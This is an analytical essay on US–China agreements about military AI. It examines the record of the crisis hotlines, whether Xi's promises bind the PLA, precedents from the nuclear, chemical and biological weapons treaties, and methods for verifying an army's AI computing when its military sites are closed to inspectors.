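As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the AI exchange planned for November took place, so there is no public list of attendees. Officials may have met quietly, postponed the meeting, or counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange.

A separate US–China "political dialogue" took place in Beijing on 12 November. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026), the head of the Communist Party's International Department spoke there, and the Americans came from political parties, business and strategic circles. Xinhua's summary doesn't mention AI.

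Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects them to address the future of the tariff truce and tariff cuts on some $30 billion of imports from each country. Neither government seems to have published plans for AI at the summit. Naming the office that will run each end of the incident channel would be more informative than another statement about human control.

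### How the existing hotlines have worked

The United States and China already have several crisis links, and China has often declined to use them. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) traces the record back to 1998, when the two governments announced a secure phone line between their presidents. The Defense Telephone Link followed in 2008.

| Year | Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
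| 1999 | American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided | The Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged radio messages, then ignored them |
| 2020 | China feared an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley reassured his Chinese counterpart over the defence link |
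| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan | The American defense secretary and top general could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | China refused the defense secretary's call on the defence link |

Freeman and McFarland attribute the pattern partly to Chinese leaders' belief that hotlines encourage the United States to take risks near China, much as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. These leaders also see a crisis as a chance to gain leverage, which a quick reassuring call could waste. Officials below the top leadership can't speak for China until it has settled on a response, which may take days, and contact with foreigners could expose them to charges of foreign influence.

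The call in 2020 worked because China wanted the information. Unofficial contacts had already told the Pentagon about China's fears, so Milley could address them. After an accident with a PLA system, China would instead have the information and the United States would be asking for it. Beijing did not use a military link to volunteer news of its own forces' mistake in any of the crises in the table.

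### Does Xi's word bind the army?

One view is that a promise by Xi binds the PLA because he chairs the CMC. Bessent comes closest to holding this view, since he treats the leaders' agreement as settled and said that competition over AI would not affect it. The Constitution gives the view some support, because Xi can give the army orders without the legislature or any ministry, so the limits on the CAC's authority don't restrict him.

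There is also a precedent from November 2023, when Xi agreed with Biden to restore the military contacts that China had cut after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The two countries' top officers spoke by video about five weeks later.

The CMC has the power to order the PLA to carry out the nuclear statement and anything agreed in Shenzhen, but it does not appear to have published any such order. A commander could not learn from Xi's known remarks in Shenzhen which decisions he may leave to a machine.

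Xi can bind the army to a commitment, but he can also release it. In September 2015 he stood beside Barack Obama and said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea where it was building artificial islands. China later put missiles on some of them. Chinese officials called the missiles defensive, but few foreign governments accepted that China had kept its promise.

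The hotline record counts against the view too. Jiang Zemin chaired the CMC in 1999 and refused the call himself, a year after his government agreed to the presidential phone line. Xi chaired it during the failures of 2016, 2022 and 2023. In those cases the army was probably following its leader's wishes, so his authority over it didn't help the Americans.

Xi's position is therefore good reason to think he could keep a promise about military AI, but it is little evidence of whether he has ordered the army to keep one.

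### What if civilian ministries carry out the promise?

The opposite view is that a promise left to civilian ministries never reaches the PLA. Jiang and Godek and Elmgren don't put it so strongly, but they propose military hotlines and subgroups, which implies that a purely civilian channel would be incomplete.

This view is mostly right about information on PLA systems, as the example of the port suggests. The topics that Chinese experts prefer would also keep the dialogue away from the PLA. Tsinghua CISS recommends beginning with misuse by non-state actors, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. Both governments fear such misuse, and the ministries could discuss it for years without mentioning PLA systems.

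The record of the hotlines gives less support to the idea that military participation would solve the problem. In 2001 a civilian ministry answered within a day, even though the collision involved a PLA fighter. In 2022 and 2023 the Americans called the Chinese military directly, without success. A military channel would put the Americans in touch with people who know what happened, but those people would still need permission to speak.

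### Do communication measures need legal scope?

Lonergan gives a reason to worry less about whom the agreements bind. She describes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. They don't limit anyone's AI or change the balance of power, and they have no means of enforcement or verification. It would follow that whether the incident channel legally covers the PLA matters little, because the channel is a way to communicate rather than a rule to obey.

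Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* is similarly modest. It recommends that technical experts from both governments meet regularly and share information, without bargaining over concessions, and that the two sides put off red lines until they trust each other more.

The hotlines support part of this argument. The Defense Telephone Link was plainly meant for the armed forces, yet China refused to use it when the American defense secretary sought a call in 2023. A clause stating that the link covered the PLA would not have helped him.

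But a channel still has to reach people who know what happened and are allowed to say so. Even if the measure doesn't need a legal connection to the PLA, it therefore needs a practical one, such as a named duty officer or a standing instruction to notify the civilian host. Neither September text provides for such a connection.

A text-based hotline, a simpler technology, might help. Freeman and McFarland discuss a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for one that would let an official acknowledge a message without formally replying. If an American captain asked about a drone swarm that had stopped responding to its operators, a junior Chinese officer could confirm that the question had arrived while his superiors decided what to say. The captain would still not know what the drones would do, but he would know that someone in China was looking into it.

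Lonergan's argument applies much better to the incident channel than to the promises about human control. A phone line is useful if someone answers it, regardless of the law. The nuclear statement and the promise Bessent described are about what armed forces may do, so they are useful only if the PLA has matching orders.

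## Checking an agreement when military sites are closed

If China and the United States turned their statements on military AI into a binding limit, and the PLA issued orders to match, each government would still want to check that the other was complying. The sites it most wanted to inspect would probably be closed to foreigners. Negotiators of the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties faced the same difficulty.

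### Nuclear safeguards and the gap for submarines

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the treaty, these inspections, known as safeguards, apply to "all peaceful nuclear activities". The treaty allows reactors in military submarines because they are not weapons, and it does not require inspectors to see them because their use is not peaceful.

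Under paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement, a country that wants to use nuclear material for a military purpose other than explosives must first make an arrangement with the agency. VCDNP (2023), a Vienna research centre, notes that the negotiators mentioned naval propulsion as an example, and that an early proposal would have required approval from the agency's board. The final text requires only the agency's agreement, on matters such as timing and reporting, and gives it no say over the military activity itself. In return, the country must promise not to make weapons from the material, tell the agency how much is outside safeguards, and let inspectors back in when the material returns to peaceful use.

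Inspectors therefore can't look inside the submarine, but they know how much uranium went into the programme and can compare that with how much comes out years later. This arrangement is much better for verification than a clause that exempts the armed forces entirely.

No country had used the paragraph before Australia decided to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. The plan could damage the credibility of the whole safeguards system, according to panel remarks in a 2025 IAEA circular. China has been one of the plan's loudest critics, so Beijing understands how another country's military exemption can weaken verification.

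The treaty doesn't require inspections in the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, but all five have accepted some voluntarily, and China was the last to do so. The Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* reports that in 1985 a Chinese delegate offered "some" civilian installations without naming any. The resulting agreement has been in force since September 1989, according to the IAEA. China chooses which facilities to offer, and the agency can inspect only those.

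Inspectors can confirm that nuclear material is still at a listed Chinese power station, but they learn nothing about warheads from this. China has greatly enlarged its nuclear arsenal since 1989 without breaking the agreement. China could make a similar offer for AI by opening a few data centres that run public chatbots. Foreign experts would learn a good deal about those chatbots but nothing about the PLA.

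### Chemical weapons: a treaty that covers armies

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons for every member, including China and the United States, so there was no reason to exempt armies. Inspectors visit declared military sites as well as industrial ones, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). Any member can also request a "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site in another member country, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. That country has no right to refuse, but the treaty organisation's council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote.

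Part X of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which governs these inspections, still lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. Logging off computers does little to hinder a search for nerve agent. An AI agreement would need a different rule, because its inspectors would be there to examine the computers.

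A government that requests a challenge inspection risks revealing its intelligence sources and then finding nothing. The right to inspect military sites also hasn't guaranteed compliance. Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed its declared chemical weapons stockpile. Less than six months later, someone used Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet origin that Russia had never declared, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

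### Biological weapons: a treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*. It has no inspections. The Soviet Union was one of its first members, but Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that it was beginning a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme when it signed, and that the programme continued under Russia into the 1990s.

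In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and repeated this explanation to a treaty conference in 1986 and to American scientists in 1988. Chas Bartolome quotes a later verdict that these explanations were "a consciously contrived fraud". The United States suspected that they were false but had no right to inspect the site. The National Security Archive recounts that the Reagan administration also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. The Sverdlovsk accusation was right, while many scientists came to think that the yellow spots attributed to the toxin were bee droppings, but it was hard to tell the sound accusation from the weak one without inspections.

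In May 1990 the United States and Britain privately confronted Moscow. Ken Alibek, a senior figure in the programme, took the programme's written denial to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. According to CISSM (2019), Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." A foreign ministry asked about an accident in a military AI system could similarly be given a denial it knows is false.

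Much of the Soviet biological weapons programme belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian pharmaceutical work, so inspectors limited to army laboratories would have missed that part. Russia agreed in 1992 to let American and British experts visit. They saw several Biopreparat sites, but the arrangement broke down before they could enter the military laboratories.

### What inspectors could learn about an army's computing

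No AI agreement with inspections exists, but researchers have proposed many ways to check one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical treaties as the strongest precedents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan, for rules on AI work that uses thousands of specialised chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared computing was used as claimed and that there was no large-scale undeclared computing. A military exemption makes the second task especially hard.

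**Chip registries** record who owns each AI chip and where it is. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few factories make the chips and a developer can spread training over many buildings. Inspectors could follow a chip from the factory to the gate of a military base without going in. Inside the base, they would depend on the army's word, unless the agreement copied paragraph 14 and required the army to declare how many chips it held.

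Chips already in use are harder to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to particular companies. They knew that another 1.12 million belonged to owners in China, but not which ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips worldwide to remain unaccounted for even after more tracing. Chinese factories also make AI chips for Huawei, and foreigners could not count those reliably without access to the factories.

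Monitoring a data centre requires access to it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as "currently deployable", although they need many people and can't watch a site continuously. Sensors could fill the gaps by measuring power use or sampling the data that passes between chips, but someone has to install them inside the building. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that data centres on military installations would be harder to inspect. Baker and colleagues suggest using equipment that both sides have examined and that reports little more than a pass or a fail. This would protect secrets far better than an open inspection, but the military would still have to allow a rival's sensor onto its base.

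Hardware-based reporting could reduce the need for site visits. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose attaching a secure processor to each AI chip to produce trustworthy reports of what the chip has done. They list unsafe military AI among the risks this could address. On an isolated military network, someone would still have to carry the reports out by hand, and Aarne and Petrie want random physical checks for tampering, at least at first.

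Rivals can't yet rely on this technology. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips would withstand attacks by a determined state, and replacing four million insecure chips could cost about $120 billion. The two countries would also have to trust the suppliers. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in chips sold to China, so the PLA is unlikely to welcome an American chip designed to report how it is used.

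**Satellites** can observe a closed military site without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten find that they reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for some 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The main clue is the cooling equipment. One automated system found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s. Satellite images also can't show whether a data centre on a base is training a model or processing payroll.

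**Energy data** could reveal much smaller sites, but only with help from the country under inspection. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), a group of 16 H100s uses about 26 kilowatts with cooling, roughly as much as 20 American homes. Electricity companies already find hidden loads of that size. But Parshall assumes that meter readings are accurate and leaves out power generated off the grid. A foreign government checking a PLA base couldn't rely on the readings, because they would come from Chinese utilities, and many bases have their own generators.

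**Interviews and whistleblowers** rely on people rather than access to buildings. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google 1,254 to Gemini, and Baker and colleagues point out that a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. They also warn that a violator could use a small, carefully chosen team, and that AI may reduce the number of people needed. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), expects whistleblowers to come forward because countries would sign it only if concern about AI were widespread.

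That expectation is less convincing for soldiers. In either country, an officer who told foreign inspectors about a secret project could go to prison, unless the treaty and domestic law protected such reports. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet its first senior defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain only in 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

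Governments would also use spies, who can work without a treaty right to enter sites. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to watch for suspicious buildings and for AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour. But they think it would be very hard to prove that no secret government data centre exists, partly because governments can press companies to falsify records.

### What a clean inspection is worth

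Suppose American officials think there is a 20 percent chance that China is breaking an agreed limit on training AI models. Inspectors are allowed to visit 90 percent of the sites where a breach could happen, and the army keeps the other 10 percent closed. If there is a breach at a site they visit, they have a 90 percent chance of finding it. They visit every open site and find nothing.

If 200 of 1,000 countries in this position are cheating, and each cheat is equally likely to use any site, 180 will use one that inspectors can enter. The inspectors will catch 162 of those. That leaves 38 undetected cheats among the 838 countries with clean reports, so a clean report lowers the officials' estimate of the chance that a country is cheating from 20 percent to about 4.5 percent.

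Now suppose every cheating country uses a closed site. The inspectors catch nobody, so all 1,000 countries get clean reports, including the 200 that are cheating. The chance that a country with a clean report is in breach is still 20 percent.

The general formula is:

**Chance of a breach after a clean report = p(1 − cd) ÷ [p(1 − cd) + (1 − p)]**

Here *p* is the chance of a breach before the inspections, *d* is the chance of finding a breach at a site that inspectors visit, and *c* is the chance that a violator would use such a site. The second example differs from the first only in *c*, which falls from 0.9 to zero. The share of sites open to inspection equals *c* only if violators pick sites at random.

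| Chance that a violator would use a closed site | Chance of a breach after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 10%, the same as the closed share of sites | 4.5% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 18.5% |
| 100% | 20% |

Baker and colleagues also argue that, in verification generally, a rational violator will choose the method least likely to be detected, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. Better inspections of civilian sites would not solve the problem. Perfect inspectors would cut the figure in the first example from 4.5 percent to 2.4 percent, but the figure in the second would stay at 20 percent.

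The formula assumes that each breach happens at one site, that inspectors never accuse an innocent country, and that 20 percent is a sensible first estimate. The 20 percent figure is invented, and real officials would argue about it. A breach spread over several open sites would be easier to catch. The formula also includes only what inspectors find, so a satellite image or a defector could change the estimate.

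For China, the right value of *c* depends on who would want to break the limit. A company racing its competitors would probably use its own data centres, which inspectors could visit. The PLA would have strong reason to use a closed base, but it might also rent computers from a firm with both civilian and military customers, in which case civilian inspections could catch the violation.

### Can a large project stay hidden?

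Some argue that a secret military project would be detected anyway because advanced AI needs so many chips and so much electricity. This is persuasive for the largest projects. Parshall calculates that a training run of 10²⁷ operations, finished within two years, would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, as much power as 26,000 homes use. Only about 50 American industrial sites use enough electricity to hide a load of that size. A new military building of that scale would probably attract attention in either country, though Koopmanschap and Barten's warning about deliberate concealment still applies.

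The reply works for a secret attempt to build the world's most capable model, but not for most of the military AI in this year's procurement notices, which needs less computing power. By Parshall's figures, a training run of 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2023, needs only about 200 H100 chips if the developer can wait two years. Retraining a downloaded model for military use takes far less, and the software that helps a drone recognise a vehicle may take even less.

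### Partial inspections still make cheating harder

The prospect of inspections can also deter violators. To avoid inspectors at civilian sites, a government has to move its secret project onto military bases, find power and cooling there, and bring in engineers it trusts. Suppose this extra trouble persuades a quarter of would-be violators to give up. The chance of a breach then falls from 20 to 15 percent before inspections begin, and it stays at 15 percent after a clean report if the remaining violators all use closed sites.

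According to Parshall, a rational violator cheats only if the chance of being caught is less than the gain from cheating divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. If the gain and the penalty are equal, inspectors need at least a 50 percent chance of catching a violation to deter it. If the gain is three times the penalty, they need at least a 75 percent chance.

Surprisingly few random visits can reach such levels. A run of 10²⁶ operations, split into groups of 16 chips, would need about 130 sites. Parshall estimates that some 235,000 American sites could hide one group, yet fewer than 3,000 random visits a year would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one group within two years. By comparison, America's workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 visits a year. The 95 percent figure assumes that inspectors may enter every candidate site and never miss a group. If the violator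 put all 130 groups on closed bases, visits elsewhere would find none of them.

An army also pays less than a company to move a project onto a base, because it already has guards, generators and people with security clearances. Inspections that exclude military sites would therefore probably restrain Chinese AI companies more than the PLA.

### A limit on training size

The most promising solution is a limit on the size of training runs, which both armies could accept without opening their weapons programmes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes a shared system for monitoring how much computing power countries use to develop military AI. Inspectors would mainly need to know how many chips an army has and how they are connected, not what its weapons can do.

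Scher and Thiergart describe one way to check an agreement at a military site. Each group of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal connections but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry a model's answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a big model across many groups. The army could keep using its models while inspectors checked the cables without examining the code. The base couldn't stay completely closed, though, because inspectors would need access to the cables.

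Armies have accepted such visits before. Under the START I treaty of 1991, American and Soviet inspectors counted missiles at each other's bases without learning how the warheads worked. China has never joined a treaty like that and has resisted three-way nuclear talks with the United States and Russia, so the PLA has much less practice admitting a rival's inspectors. Its experience with inspections comes mainly from the chemical weapons treaty.

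A size limit would also leave out some of the AI that worries neighbouring countries most. Baker and colleagues observe that small models may often be enough for narrow military uses, although *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that the amount of computing may track danger more closely in military AI than in AI generally. Counting chips also would not show whether a drone needs an officer's approval to fire, and its operators might change that with a software update. A limit on training size would do more to address very capable models that might escape control or carry out large cyberattacks.

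### The same test for American military computing

An official in Beijing could do the same calculation about the United States. If Chinese inspectors could visit American companies' data centres but no military or intelligence sites, and any American violation would occur only at the closed sites, a report of no violations should not reassure Beijing at all.

A list of sites closed to inspectors would have to include more than army bases. El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, uses about 30 megawatts at a national laboratory in California and does classified work on nuclear weapons. It belongs to the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon. Private cloud companies also run classified systems for the government. An exemption for "military sites" might not cover El Capitan or these cloud systems, while one for "national security" could cover almost anything the government chose.

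However, China would start with better information than the United States. Parshall could estimate how many American buildings might hide a group of chips because the United States publishes detailed surveys of buildings and electricity use. Congress, auditors and journalists also reveal much about American military spending. Far less public information is available to an American analyst studying the PLA, so closing military sites in both countries leaves the United States more uncertain than China.

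A government can be open about a building without revealing what it does there. The National Security Agency built a data centre on a National Guard base in Utah, with a reported power supply of 65 megawatts. Journalists wrote about it during construction, and it was visible from satellites. But the public didn't learn how much of the world's communications the agency was collecting until Edward Snowden leaked its documents in 2013. If an American negotiator asks how many AI chips the PLA keeps on its bases, China can reasonably ask how many the NSA keeps in Utah.
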